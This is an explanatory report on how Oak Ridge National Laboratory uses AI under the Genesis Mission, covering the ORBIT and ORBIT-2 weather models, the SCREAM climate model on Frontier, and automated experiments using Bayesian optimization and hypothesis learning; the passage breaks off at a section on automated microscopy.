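# How Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses AI under the Genesis Mission

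## What Oak Ridge described in October 2026

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) is a US government research laboratory in eastern Tennessee that houses Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. In October 2026 the laboratory described using artificial intelligence (AI) under the Genesis Mission to optimize supercomputer applications, to study climate modeling and energy planning, and to help scientists propose and test hypotheses. The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy programme that began in November 2025 and aims to speed up science by joining AI, supercomputers, data and laboratories in one platform.

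These are different kinds of work. Optimizing an application means changing the code or settings of a scientific program, such as a model of the ocean or of a nuclear reactor, so that it reaches the same answer in less time. In climate and energy research, the AI's output is itself the scientific product, such as a forecast or an estimate of how much power a region will need. For hypotheses, scientists use AI earlier in the research, when they are deciding what is worth testing.

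They also differ in how easily anyone can tell whether AI has helped. Checking a faster application only requires running the old and new versions on the same input and comparing the outputs and times. Climate scientists can't yet check a projection for 2060 against the actual climate, so they test their models on past decades and hope that skill there carries over. Hypotheses are probably the hardest case, because an AI system can propose something true that any specialist would have tried next anyway, which saves very little.

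### Results, work under way and aims

Oak Ridge and its partners have published a good deal about their AI work, and most of it mixes finished work with plans. The clearest results are trained models. ORNL reports that its researchers used the Frontier supercomputer to train what it called the world's largest AI model for weather prediction. An April 2026 story in OLCF's *artificial intelligence*, a news list from the laboratory's computing facility, describes another model trained on Frontier, this one of magnetic turbulence in a plasma, the electrically charged gas found in stars and fusion reactors. Both models existed when they were announced, but the "hyperlocal, ultra-accurate forecasts" that ORNL expected from the weather model were still an aim at that point.

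Energy work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a proposed AI platform for power grid operators, who now rely on firsthand experience and limited data to make decisions (PNNL, 2026). The National Laboratory of the Rockies leads the effort, Oak Ridge and Argonne National Laboratory co-lead it, and six more laboratories support them. Operating a grid in real time differs from planning which power stations to build, though both use much of the same data.

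Oak Ridge is also using AI to help with experiments. It has an automated laboratory that takes images of growing plants, and ORNL's *Transforming biodesign for the nation's energy and security* describes how AI software on Frontier analyses the data as they arrive and recommends adjustments while each experiment is running. The scientists want to improve the way roots "mine" scarce minerals from soil. The software helps them test hypotheses, and coming up with hypotheses would be a further step.

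On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy announced that Oak Ridge would lead nine Genesis projects and contribute to 32 more, according to ORNL. Those awards were only a few months old by October, so they are better evidence of what the laboratory intends to do than of what it has done.

The broadest claims are either goals or unmeasured. ORNL writes that AI systems which guide experiments, modeling and decisions "greatly reduce time to solution", but gives no figure or baseline. The Department of Energy's goal for the whole programme is to double the productivity and impact of American research and development. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, was more guarded about how to get there. In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *Oak Ridge National Lab Advances AI Infrastructure for Genesis Mission*, at a trade exposition in May 2026, she said that connecting the department's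 machines and data means overcoming cultural as well as technical barriers.

### The laboratory and its computing facility

A US national laboratory is a research institution that the federal government owns and funds, often because the work needs equipment too large or too expensive for a university. The Department of Energy has 17 of them. At nearly all of them, a contractor employs the scientists and runs the site under the department's supervision. Oak Ridge's contractor is UT-Battelle, a nonprofit partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organization Battelle. Most of the money comes from the department, which Congress funds each year.

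The site, near Knoxville, dates from 1943, when the Manhattan Project built a reactor there to help develop the atomic bomb. It is now the department's largest science and energy laboratory, according to The Washington Times' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory*. Some of its staff work to protect AI systems from attack. In ORNL's *Turning AI into something we can trust*, Edmon Begoli, who directs the laboratory's Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research, says the work should be done now because attacks on AI are not yet as constant as attacks on internet-connected computers.

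The supercomputers belong to the laboratory's Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF). It is a "user facility", meaning scientists from elsewhere can apply to use it. CASC's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) National Center for Computational Sciences* lists government, academia and industry among the places they come from. Applicants write a proposal, and reviewers judge the science and whether the applicants' program can make good use of such a large machine. Successful teams receive an allocation of node-hours. A node is one of the many linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and a node-hour is the use of one node for an hour. Scientists who publish their results generally pay nothing.

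That budget is one reason to optimize programs. A team whose program runs twice as fast can do twice as many runs on the same allocation, or the same number in finer detail.

AI research on Oak Ridge's machines often involves other institutions. In 2024, a team from several institutions trained a model on Frontier to design proteins, and the work became a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. OLCF lists that story alongside the laboratory's own projects and one by Argonne on designing carbon materials with AI, so a project's place on the list does not show that Oak Ridge did the research. Some of the facility's work has little to do with AI. OLCF (2025) describes a small quantum computer cluster, installed to find out how such machines could work with conventional ones, and a course that teaches people to build and operate a computing cluster from scratch.

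Frontier has been Oak Ridge's main machine since 2022. It is an exascale computer, able to do more than a billion billion calculations a second. Teknovation.biz, a Tennessee business news site, ranked it second in the world in November 2025, behind El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In July 2026 OLCF still called Frontier the world's most powerful supercomputer "for open science". Both can be true because El Capitan is used mainly for secret work on nuclear weapons. Lux, a supercomputer for AI, joined Frontier in autumn 2026, and ORNL expects a third machine, Discovery, in 2028.

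### Simulations, models and agents

These machines mostly run simulations, which calculate how a system behaves from the equations that govern it. A climate simulation divides the atmosphere into cells, works out how temperature, pressure and wind in each cell change over a short step of time, then repeats the calculation for the next step. Adding detail requires much more computation. If scientists halve the width of the cells in all three directions, they have eight times as many cells, and they usually have to halve the time step as well, so the work grows about sixteenfold. Scientists also use simulation at very small scales. Debsindhu Bhowmik, Serena Chen, John Gounley and their colleagues at Oak Ridge, for instance, simulated the motion of molecules in the virus that causes COVID-19 to look for ways to inhibit it.

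A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. This suits both calculations on a grid of cells and neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current AI. Each node of Frontier has four GPUs and one ordinary processor, and the GPUs supply nearly all of the machine's speed. A program written for ordinary processors gets no benefit from the GPUs until somebody adapts it. Some scientific programs are decades old and hundreds of thousands of lines long, so adapting them is slow, specialized work and an obvious task to try AI on.

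The AI is usually a language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Because computer code is also text, a programmer can give the model a slow routine and ask for a version that runs on Frontier's GPUs. The new code may run quickly but give slightly wrong answers, so comparing the two versions' outputs matters as much as comparing their run times.

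An AI agent goes further by using a language model to choose steps, run tools and act on the results. It might compile the new routine, read the error message, correct the code and try again, without anyone typing in between. The Department of Energy's *Models Team Fact Sheet* lists tasks for agents under the Genesis Mission that range from developing hypotheses and running simulations to executing experiments. An agent that can do these things can also do damage on a machine it shares with other scientists. In August 2026, OLCF announced a lecture on how to protect the privileged actions an agent might take at a computing facility and how to make sure its science is correct.

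Oak Ridge's work also often involves foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A weather foundation model might learn general patterns from many decades of atmospheric data, then need much less training for a particular job, such as forecasting rainfall in one region. Scientists do the large initial training only once and reuse the result. ORNL's *AI-driven projects for national scientific challenges* lists a "foundation model factory" among the projects that Oak Ridge leads.

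A surrogate model has the narrower purpose of imitating a slow simulation quickly. Scientists run the simulation many times with different inputs, train a neural network to predict the output from the input, and then use the network instead. The turbulence model of April 2026 shows why this is useful, since turbulence involves swirls of many sizes at once and takes a great deal of computing to simulate directly. Whether a surrogate is worth building depends on how often people use it. Suppose one simulation takes ten hours and the network needs a thousand of them for training. The team has then used 10,000 hours of computing before the first useful prediction, and benefits only if it would otherwise have run more than a thousand further simulations, or if it needs answers faster than the simulation can produce them. A surrogate can also be wrong without warning on inputs unlike its training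 data, which may be the cases that interest scientists most.

A hypothesis is a claim about the world specific enough that an experiment or simulation could produce evidence against it. "Plants could help to recover valuable minerals" is too vague. "Plants with this version of the gene take up more nickel from this soil than plants without it" is specific enough, because a scientist could grow both kinds, measure the nickel and find no difference. Language models easily produce vague claims like the first, so the number of ideas an AI system has generated is a poor measure of how useful it is to science.

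### Why official pages say "Super Intelligence"

After September 2026, readers of Oak Ridge's website will see "super intelligence", or "SI", used to mean AI. OLCF, for example, says Lux will accelerate "SI-driven research". The phrase can badly mislead, because AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field.

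The reason is Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to use the new term for AI in general. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

Agencies quickly began replacing "AI" with "super intelligence". The National Institute of Standards and Technology last edited its topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. In July, the full title of the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) included the phrase "AI-Driven Scientific Discovery". By 8 October, the department had published *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) about the same programme.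 On 8 October, SLAC (2026), a national laboratory in California, described its own award as "Super Intelligence (SI)-driven" in a headline, although the page's web address still contains "ai-driven".

Some agencies have also reworded pages published before the order, so the date on an official page doesn't reliably show which terms the agency used at the time. NIST's page dates from 2017. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer, is dated May 2024 but cites an executive order issued more than two years later.

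ORNL has not settled on either "SI" or "AI". It has a section headed "SI" and, close by, a strategy to combine "HPC, AI, and quantum", where HPC is high-performance computing. In November 2026, ORNL introduced Lux as an "SI+HPC supercomputer" in the news on *The Genesis Mission*. It had called the machine an AI cluster when it first announced it thirteen months earlier.

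## Climate models on the Frontier supercomputer, 2022 to 2026

The first climate model to run on nearly all of Frontier calculated winds, clouds and rain from physical equations, without AI. Climate models have worked this way for decades, but this one ran in much finer detail than earlier computers allowed. Oak Ridge's AI models, which came later, learn from weather records and the output of physical models. They run far faster than physical models, but it is much less clear how they would behave in a climate warmer than any on record.

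### How a physical climate model works

The cells of a physical climate model sit in layers, stacked in columns that cover the globe. Its equations, which express the laws of motion and the conservation of energy, air and water, determine how much air, heat and moisture each cell exchanges with its neighbors during one time step. The step has to be short enough that air can't cross an entire cell before the step ends. A wind of 50 meters per second needs about 33 minutes to cross a cell 100 km wide, but only one minute to cross a cell 3 km wide.

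Models need a separate way to account for anything smaller than a cell. A thunderstorm 10 km across disappears into the average of a 100 km cell, even though it carries a lot of heat and water upward. Modelers therefore write a formula, called a parameterization, that estimates the combined effect of such storms from the cell's averages. For example, if the air is warm and moist near the ground and cold above, the formula moves some heat up and turns some of the moisture into rain. These approximations are a substantial source of uncertainty in long-range projections, according to *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026). Tall storm clouds are especially important to model accurately because they drive the circulation of air in the tropics, according to *Using Next Generation Exascale Supercomputers to Understand the Climate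 Crisis* (ACM, 2023).

The obvious remedy is to shrink the cells until the grid can resolve storms, but that takes far more computation. Halving the horizontal spacing turns each column into four and requires halving the time step too, so with the same number of layers, the work grows 4 × 2 = 8 times. (The sixteenfold increase described earlier also included twice as many layers.) Brian Gross, director of the Environmental Modeling Center at the US weather agency NOAA, gives the same factor of eight in The Next Platform's *Climate Simulation Screams On The Frontier Exascale Supercomputer*. Getting from 100 km to about 3 km takes five halvings, which increases the work 8⁵ = 32,768 times. A simulation that takes an hour on the coarse grid would take nearly four years on the fine one, using the same computer.

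### A storm-resolving model on Frontier

The Department of Energy's climate model is the Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM). Its first version had a standard grid of about 100 km and a high-resolution grid of 25 km, according to *Kilometer-Scale E3SM Land Model Simulation over North America* (2025). SCREAM, the Simple Cloud-Resolving E3SM Atmosphere Model, has a grid of 3.25 km, fine enough for its equations to produce a thunderstorm without a special formula. It still needs such formulas, called parameterizations, for turbulence, radiation and the behavior of droplets and ice inside clouds.

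The developers rewrote the whole model to use Frontier's GPUs, replacing the old Fortran code with C++. They had ten days to test it on the new machine, according to *Cloud-resolving climate model meets world's fastest supercomputer* (2023). E3SM reports that SCREAM reached 1.26 simulated years per day on 8,192 of Frontier's nodes. In November 2023, it won the first Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling. Mark Taylor of Sandia National Laboratories led the nineteen-member team, which included two members from Oak Ridge, Matthew Norman and Sarat Sreepathi.

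Before the move to Frontier, 40 days was a long run for this model. The team completed year-long simulations in 2023, according to E3SM's *Gordon Bell Prize Team*, and OLCF wrote that 40-year simulations were now "within reach". At the prize-winning speed, 40 years would take 32 days on more than four-fifths of Frontier, or about 6.2 million node-hours. That is possible but hard to justify at a facility that many other scientists share, and climate scientists usually want several runs to separate a trend from chance. Each simulated year would also use roughly 470 megawatt-hours of electricity, based on Hu and colleagues' figure of 0.78 simulated days per megawatt-hour for SCREAM.

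Other physical models have since run faster. *Integrating a Python Dynamical core into ICON* (2026) compares several at a spacing of 1.25 km. It lists SCREAM at 26 simulated days per day, a figure rescaled from its actual runs, and the European model ICON at about 146, in a simulation that also included the ocean and the carbon cycle.

AI offers a different way to reduce the energy that simulations use. In June 2026 Hu and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA and three Department of Energy laboratories other than Oak Ridge, described an AI surrogate for SCREAM. They trained it on only 17 days of SCREAM's output, and it produces 48 simulated days per megawatt-hour, about 60 times as many as SCREAM. A climate simulation has to stay realistic for decades, but so far they have shown the surrogate running for only 24 hours at a time, and errors in the large-scale weather grow as it runs.

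### ORBIT, a model for forecasting

Oak Ridge has built its own AI models, none of which is a surrogate for SCREAM. The first, the Oak Ridge Base Foundation Model for Earth System Predictability (ORBIT), forecasts the weather up to 30 days ahead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*ORBIT*, 2024) trained it in two stages. They first used 1.2 million snapshots of simulated weather, six hours apart and on a grid of about 156 km, from ten climate models in CMIP6, an international project that compares such models. They then fine-tuned it on data for 1979 to 2018 from ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model).

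ORBIT is a vision transformer, a type of neural network first developed for images. It treats each weather variable as an image of the globe and divides that image into small patches. In a step called self-attention, the network compares every patch with every other, so pressure over the Pacific, for example, can affect the forecast for Tennessee. The team built versions with 115 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 113 billion parameters, which are the numbers a network adjusts as it learns.

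The largest version doesn't fit in the memory of one GPU, so the main technical advance was a way of splitting it up. Much of the work in a transformer consists of multiplying the data, x, by one matrix of parameters, A, and then by another, B. The team gave each GPU some columns of A and the matching rows of B. Each GPU computes its own part, and the sum of the parts equals the full product:

xAB = xA₁B₁ + xA₂B₂ + xA₃B₃ + …

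No GPU has to hold the whole model. On 512 GPUs, this method could handle a model of 143 billion parameters, while two standard methods could handle at most 20 billion and 73 billion. The team's largest speed tests used 49,152 GPUs (6,144 nodes). At that scale, the largest model could process all 1.2 million snapshots in 0.8 hours. Wang and colleagues count each of Frontier's graphics cards as two GPUs because it contains two processors, while the SCREAM team counted it as one.

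Prasanna Balaprakash, who directs Oak Ridge's AI programs, told OLCF (2024) that nobody had trained a weather model this large before. He may well be right, but the published forecasts come from the 115-million-parameter version, which is about a thousand times smaller than the one that set the record. The team tested the smaller version on 2020 weather and scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the long-term average.

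For forecasts one day ahead, ORBIT did about as well on most variables as ClimaX, an AI model of the same size; FourCastNet, an AI model with a finer grid; and IFS, the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. At 14 days ORBIT scored up to 52% higher than IFS, and at 30 days up to 9% higher than ClimaX. Scores are low two weeks ahead, so a small gain can be a large percentage. A rise from 0.20 to 0.30, for example, would count as a 50% improvement. ORBIT's training also penalizes squared error, which favors an average of the possible outcomes, and a correlation score can rate that average above a single sharp forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place. The team took the other models' scores from earlier papers and left out GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, two well-known AI forecasting models that its paper cites.

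There is some evidence that larger models adapt to a new task with less data. To reach a similar score on 30-day forecasts, the 115-million-parameter model needed about 76,000 fine-tuning samples, the 1-billion model about 47,000 and the 10-billion model 32,800. The test doesn't show whether larger models end up making better forecasts, because it stopped once the scores were similar.

### ORBIT-2 and downscaling

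A cell 156 km wide is too coarse for most local decisions because it can contain a mountain range, a valley and a city with very different rainfall. Downscaling estimates the detail inside such cells. The traditional physical method is to run a regional climate model, which covers a smaller area on a finer grid and takes the weather at its edges from the global model. The statistical method is to find relationships between past coarse weather maps and local measurements, then apply them to new coarse maps. The coarse map alone doesn't determine the local detail, since many local patterns have the same average.

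ORBIT-2 uses AI for the statistical method. Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained it on pairs of maps of the same moment, one with cells four times as wide as the other. Some pairs came from ERA5 and covered the globe, at spacings from 622 km down to 28 km. Others came from two sets of US weather-station data, PRISM and DAYMET, and paired 16 km maps with 4 km maps. The network receives 23 variables, including humidity, wind and temperature at several heights, and returns three.

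Self-attention requires much more computation on finer maps. Halving the spacing gives four times as many patches, and therefore sixteen times as many pairs to compare. ORBIT-2 reduces this computation in two main ways. Most of the network works on the coarse map, while a small side branch roughly enlarges that map, so the main network only has to learn a correction. ORBIT-2 also cuts the map into tiles and compares patches only within a tile, because rain in Ohio depends mostly on the weather nearby. The tiles overlap slightly to avoid visible seams. On one task, the first change made training 660 times faster than with a standard vision transformer. The largest of the four versions has 10 billion parameters, and the team ran it on 65,536 GPUs, again counting two per card. These were spread across 8,192 nodes, the same number that SCREAM used.

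The team published accuracy results for the two smaller versions, on maps sharpened from 28 km to 7 km resolution. The scores below are R², which measures how closely predictions follow the observed values and is 1 when they match exactly.

| Test at 7 km | 9.5 million parameters | 126 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| US daily minimum temperature | 0.991 (typical error 3.8 °C) | 0.999 (typical error 0.5 °C) |
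| US daily rain and snow | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| Global daily rain and snow | 0.986 | 0.986 |

A high R² can mean little for temperature. The smaller model scored 0.991 despite a typical error of almost 4 °C, because temperature varies so much between summer and winter, and between Florida and Minnesota, that even a rough map gets most of the variation right. The team's table of 7 km results lacks a useful baseline, such as a rival downscaling model or plain interpolation, which just smooths the coarse map. It does show that the larger network is much better for US temperature but no better for global rainfall.

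The inputs also made these tests easier. For the US tests, the network received DAYMET data at 28 km and had to reproduce the same data at 7 km, so it was in effect sharpening a blurred copy of the answer. In practice, its input would be a coarse map from a forecast or a climate model, which can already have the rain in the wrong place.

The first version of the paper, which Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025) posted in May, included a harder test. The team gave the model rainfall from ERA5 and, without further training it on satellite data, compared its output with satellite measurements. R² was 0.90. For the final version, the team fine-tuned the model on satellite measurements and gave it coarse versions of them as input, and R² rose to 0.986. The final version omits the 0.90 result, which is probably the better guide to how ORBIT-2 would perform on unfamiliar data.

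Oak Ridge's publicity makes larger claims than the paper. In OLCF's *World's largest AI model for weather forecasting gets a big boost* (2025), lead author Xiao Wang says the model gives results "in milliseconds at close to 99 percent accuracy" and can show variations "even from house to house". The 99% seems to be the R² score, which is not the share of forecasts that turn out right. The finest grid in the paper has cells 0.9 km wide, large enough to cover a whole neighborhood. The team used that grid to test how large a map the system could process and did not check the map against observations. The speed claim is accurate for the smallest version, which needs about 4 milliseconds on one node to produce a global map at 28 km, while the largest needs about half a second. But ORBIT-2 only adds detail, so it needs a coarse forecast to start from. OLCF describes using ORBIT to make the forecast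 and ORBIT-2 to refine it for uses such as managing water levels at dams.

### Weather forecasts, climate projections and a warmer world

A weather forecast predicts what the atmosphere will do next, given its current state. A climate projection estimates how the usual weather would change if conditions such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air changed. An AI forecasting model can learn from thousands of past cases, but none of them has the same conditions as a projection of 2060.

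The main objection to using AI for climate is that a network trained on past weather learns which conditions tend to occur together, and some of those patterns may not hold in a warmer world. In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) reports on an early test from AIMIP, a project that compares AI models of the atmosphere trained on ERA5. The models did well at short-term forecasting, which they were built for. When the researchers raised the temperature of the whole ocean by the same amount, the models' results differed widely and were mostly unreliable. Schmidt attributes this to the networks' heavy reliance on persistence, since tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's. After a sudden warming of the sea, they tend to keep the atmosphere as it was, while a physical model would warm it. Schmidt concludes that "none of these emulators are real climate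 models yet", noting that they don't respond to carbon dioxide.

ORBIT could have the same problem, since its fine-tuning also used ERA5. Its initial training on climate simulations may help, but its test year came only two years after the fine-tuning data ended, when the climate was almost the same.

ORBIT-2 has a better defense, because downscaling is an easier task for the AI. A physical model can work out how much the world warms, so ORBIT-2 only has to estimate how the change varies from place to place, which depends partly on mountains and coastlines that will still be there in 2060. Its training data also cover climates from deserts to rainforests, so much of what a warmer Minnesota might experience already happens somewhere else. I find this only partly convincing as a general argument, because local relationships can also change. When snow disappears from a slope, for example, the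 dark ground absorbs more sunlight and the slope warms faster than its surroundings. A network trained on decades of snowy winters could miss this. Data from warmer places may also be an imperfect guide to a warmer Minnesota, because its winter days would still be short.

A stronger reply is to train on simulations of the future. *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX* (Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI downscaling. The first learns from observations, and the paper reports broad concern about whether it works outside the conditions of its training period. The second learns to imitate a regional climate model, which can simulate a warmer century, so its training data include hotter climates. CORDEX, an international project on regional climate, has compared 40 AI models from more than 20 institutions and found that the second kind can reproduce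 key climate statistics and even certain extremes, but it also copies the regional model's mistakes. ORBIT-2 belongs mostly to the first kind, since its training data describe the past.

The objection also applies to physical models, because modelers adjust their parameterizations partly to match today's climate, and a formula for storms could go wrong in a warmer one. But physical models also build in the conservation of energy and water, which holds in any climate. ORBIT-2 doesn't strictly enforce conservation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the rain in its small cells may not add up to the rain in the large cell they came from. The researchers advise caution where that balance matters and call for more testing before climate services rely on the model.

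Researchers elsewhere are working on the problem directly. Schmidt describes one idea, which is to run physical models with nearly random ocean temperatures and train a network on the results, so that it can't rely on persistence. Another is to combine physics and AI in one model. In November 2026 the research institute Ai2 announced NeuralGCM+, a hybrid meant to simulate the atmosphere and ocean together. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model into a tool* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is providing about $5 million and that the plans include making the model reliable in a warmer world.

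### Oak Ridge's climate work in 2026

In 2026, Oak Ridge and its partners have reported mostly on putting ORBIT-2 to use. In February, E3SM's *Best Paper Award at SC25* (2026) said that the team was integrating it into Earth-2, NVIDIA's collection of weather and climate software, which could bring it to many more users. The team also planned to extend the work to E3SM's land model and to improve how ORBIT-2 handles bias and uncertainty. Better uncertainty estimates would be valuable because a single detailed map does not show how well the coarse data determine local conditions in each place.

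AMD, which makes Frontier's GPUs and helped to develop ORBIT-2, has also applied the model to global forecasts, in *ORBIT-2 based Weather and Climate Downscaling and Downscaled Global Forecasts*. This is closer to practical use than sharpening a blurred copy of the observations, because a real forecast contains errors that will carry over into the detailed map.

Oak Ridge staff also co-wrote *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026). Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as its developers add parameters, data or computing time. They have practical relevance for Oak Ridge, which has trained weather models of up to 113 billion parameters and published forecast scores for one with 115 million. The researchers ran the study on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

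None of this work tests ORBIT-2 in a warmer climate. Researchers could do so by training it on the past decades of a regional climate simulation, giving it coarse maps of the 2080s from the same simulation, and comparing its output with the simulation's own detailed maps.

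## Laboratory experiments that choose their next measurement, 2020 to 2025

Growing a crystal film or heating a powder can take hours, so nobody can try every combination of temperature, pressure and ingredients. In the early 2020s, scientists at Oak Ridge built instruments whose software uses the results so far to pick the next measurement. Most of this software is statistical and contains no language model.

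### How the loop works

The instrument makes a measurement, and software turns the result into a numerical score. A statistical model then updates its predictions for every untried setting, a rule picks one of those settings, and the instrument measures again. People still decide which settings can vary, how to calculate the score and when to stop.

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. For each untried setting, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near settings that the instrument has already measured and grows with distance from them.

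Bayesian optimization uses both numbers to choose the next experiment. It has to balance trying settings that look good against trying settings it knows little about. One common rule is to pick the setting with the highest expected improvement (EI):

EI(x) = (μ(x) − y⁺ − ξ) Φ(Z) + σ(x) φ(Z), where Z = (μ(x) − y⁺ − ξ) / σ(x)

- x is a possible setting, such as a particular temperature and pressure.
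- μ(x) is the predicted score at that setting, and σ(x) is its standard deviation.
- y⁺ is the best score so far.
- ξ is a small number, zero or above, that pushes the method towards uncertain settings.
- Φ(Z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below Z, and φ(Z) is the height of that curve at Z.

When ξ is zero, the formula gives the average amount by which the next result would improve on the current best, counting any worse result as zero.

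Suppose the best score so far is 10 and there are two options. Option A has a predicted score of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Option B has a predicted score of only 9.5 but a standard deviation of 3. With ξ = 0:

A: Z = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so EI = 0.5 × 0.841 + 0.5 × 0.242 ≈ 0.54

B: Z = −0.5 / 3 ≈ −0.17, so EI = −0.5 × 0.434 + 3 × 0.393 ≈ 0.96

The method tries B because it might improve the score by several points, which A can't do. It makes this choice even though B has a 57% chance of scoring below 10, compared with 16% for A. This rule is sensible when a bad result only wastes time, but the formula doesn't account for experiments that could damage the equipment.

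### Growing thin films

In *Autonomous synthesis of thin film materials with pulsed laser deposition* (2023), Harris, Biswas and colleagues used this rule at Oak Ridge to grow tungsten diselenide, a material that can form layers a few atoms thick. Laser pulses knocked material off two targets, and some of it settled on a small heated chip. The program could vary the chip's temperature, the gas pressure and the laser energy on each target. The team allowed 15 values for each of these four settings, which gives 15⁴ = 50,625 combinations.

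After growing each film, the system shone a laser on it and recorded the spectrum of the scattered light. A good crystal produces a tall, narrow peak, so the system scored each film by dividing the peak's height above the surrounding spectrum by its width.

The researchers chose the settings for the first 10 films, and the program chose them for the next 115. The 125 films covered about 0.25% of the possible combinations. The program predicted that the best films would grow at about 526 °C and 71 millitorr, close to the 500 °C and 100 millitorr typical of earlier studies. It also found a separate range of higher pressures, 200 to 350 millitorr, that gave fairly good films. The search ended without settling on a single best setting. To check the model, the team grew ten more films at different temperatures, in a region with almost no earlier samples, and the model correctly predicted how the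 score would rise and fall.

Harris and colleagues report a roughly tenfold increase in speed. Their system made 21 films a day, and they estimate that a person using the same chamber in the traditional way makes two or three, which is a 7- to 10-fold increase. Most of the increase probably comes from automation, including a wheel that holds ten chips and lets the system run unattended. A machine that picked its settings at random would be about as fast. To find out how much the program's choices helped, researchers would have to run the same equipment with random or evenly spaced settings and compare the results.

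The program also mapped good and bad conditions but gave no explanation for the pattern. The researchers inferred from images of the vapor that films in the higher pressure range may grow by a different process, from nanoparticles.

### Weighing physical models written by people

A Gaussian process contains no physics, which limits how much it can learn from a few measurements. *Hypothesis-Driven Automated Experiment in Scanning Probe Microscopy*, by Liu, Morozovska and colleagues (2022), reports that a Gaussian process is often less than ten times as efficient as measuring on a regular grid. Their group at Oak Ridge, led by Sergei Kalinin, had a different approach, which it called hypothesis learning.

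*Hypothesis learning in automated experiment* (Ziatdinov, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. People first write several equations, each expressing a possible physical explanation, and give a plausible range for each unknown constant. For the first few steps, the program fits every equation to the data and rewards the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the unmeasured points. Fitting them all is slow, so after that it fits only one per step. It usually picks the equation with the best average reward, but sometimes picks one at random so that it doesn't keep testing only the equation that did best early on. The equation gains a point if the uncertainty has fallen since the previous step and otherwise loses one. The program then takes its next measurement where that equation's prediction is least certain.

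The reward depends on a model's certainty rather than its accuracy. The researchers reasoned that a correct model should reduce uncertainty as data come in. They tested this on artificial data, where they knew which of three equations was right, and repeated the test from 30 random starting points. The right equation generally earned the highest rewards, and it stood out more clearly when the program had three opening rounds, instead of one, with all the equations.

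The basic method fails if the right equation isn't on the list. Ziatdinov and colleagues therefore combined each equation with a Gaussian process, which can adjust the prediction towards the data where the equation is wrong. This improves the predictions but makes the comparison between equations less decisive, because even a wrong equation's predictions can now become steadily more certain.

Their first real experiment used a film of bismuth ferrite containing samarium, whose concentration rose from 0% at one end to 20% at the other. Pure bismuth ferrite is ferroelectric, meaning it has a built-in electric polarization that a voltage can reverse. With 20% samarium, it is no longer ferroelectric. The team marked 56 locations along the film. At each location the program chose, a microscope with a fine conducting tip applied a varying voltage and recorded the film's response. The plotted response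 forms a loop, and the team used its area as the score.

The program compared two equations for how the area changes as samarium increases. In one, the area shrinks smoothly to a constant level, and in the other it jumps at a critical concentration. After measurements at both ends of the film and at 12 locations chosen by the program, the equation with the jump had an average reward of 0.56, against 0.13 for the smooth one. The data did have a jump, at about 17% samarium, but the program had trouble fitting the equation because there was also a prominent peak just before the jump, which neither equation predicted. The researchers concluded that they needed a better model.

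Liu and colleagues got a clearer answer in their 2022 experiment, which used an 80-nanometer-thick film of barium titanate, another ferroelectric. A voltage pulse from the microscope's tip reverses the polarization in a small patch called a domain. To find out what limits the domain's growth, the team wrote four equations for its radius, r, given the pulse's voltage, V, and duration, t. The other letters are constants that the program estimates.

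| Model | What limits the domain's growth | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Energy balance, with thick domain walls | r = r_c + r₀ √((V/V_c)^(2/3) − 1) |
| II | Energy balance, with very thin walls | r = r_c + r₀ ∛((V/V_c)² − 1) |
| III | Obstacles in the material that pin the moving wall | r = V^α log t |
| IV | Slow movement of electric charge across the surface | r = V^α t^β |

The microscope wrote a domain, imaged it, measured its size and erased it before writing the next. If the image was poor, the software discarded it and repeated the measurement. The first 18 pulses were random, and the program chose the next 40. Model III received the most reward, and the team concluded that pinned walls control domain growth in this film.

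This result is plausible, but only models III and IV were serious competitors, because longer pulses clearly made larger domains and models I and II don't include time. Model IV's exponents were α = 0.81 and β = 0.33, at or near the bottom of their allowed ranges (0.8 to 1.2 and 0.33 to 1.2). It might have fitted better with wider ranges, but its theory predicts values of about 1 and 0.5, so the low values are also evidence against it. Model III's exponent was 0.38, fairly close to the one-third that its theory predicts for high voltages.

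### INTERSECT and the automated electron microscope

The barium titanate experiment depended on a custom chain of software. The microscope's computer saved each domain size to Google Drive. A program on Google's cloud service then calculated the next pulse and sent it back through Google Drive. Another team with a different instrument would have had to rebuild much of this.

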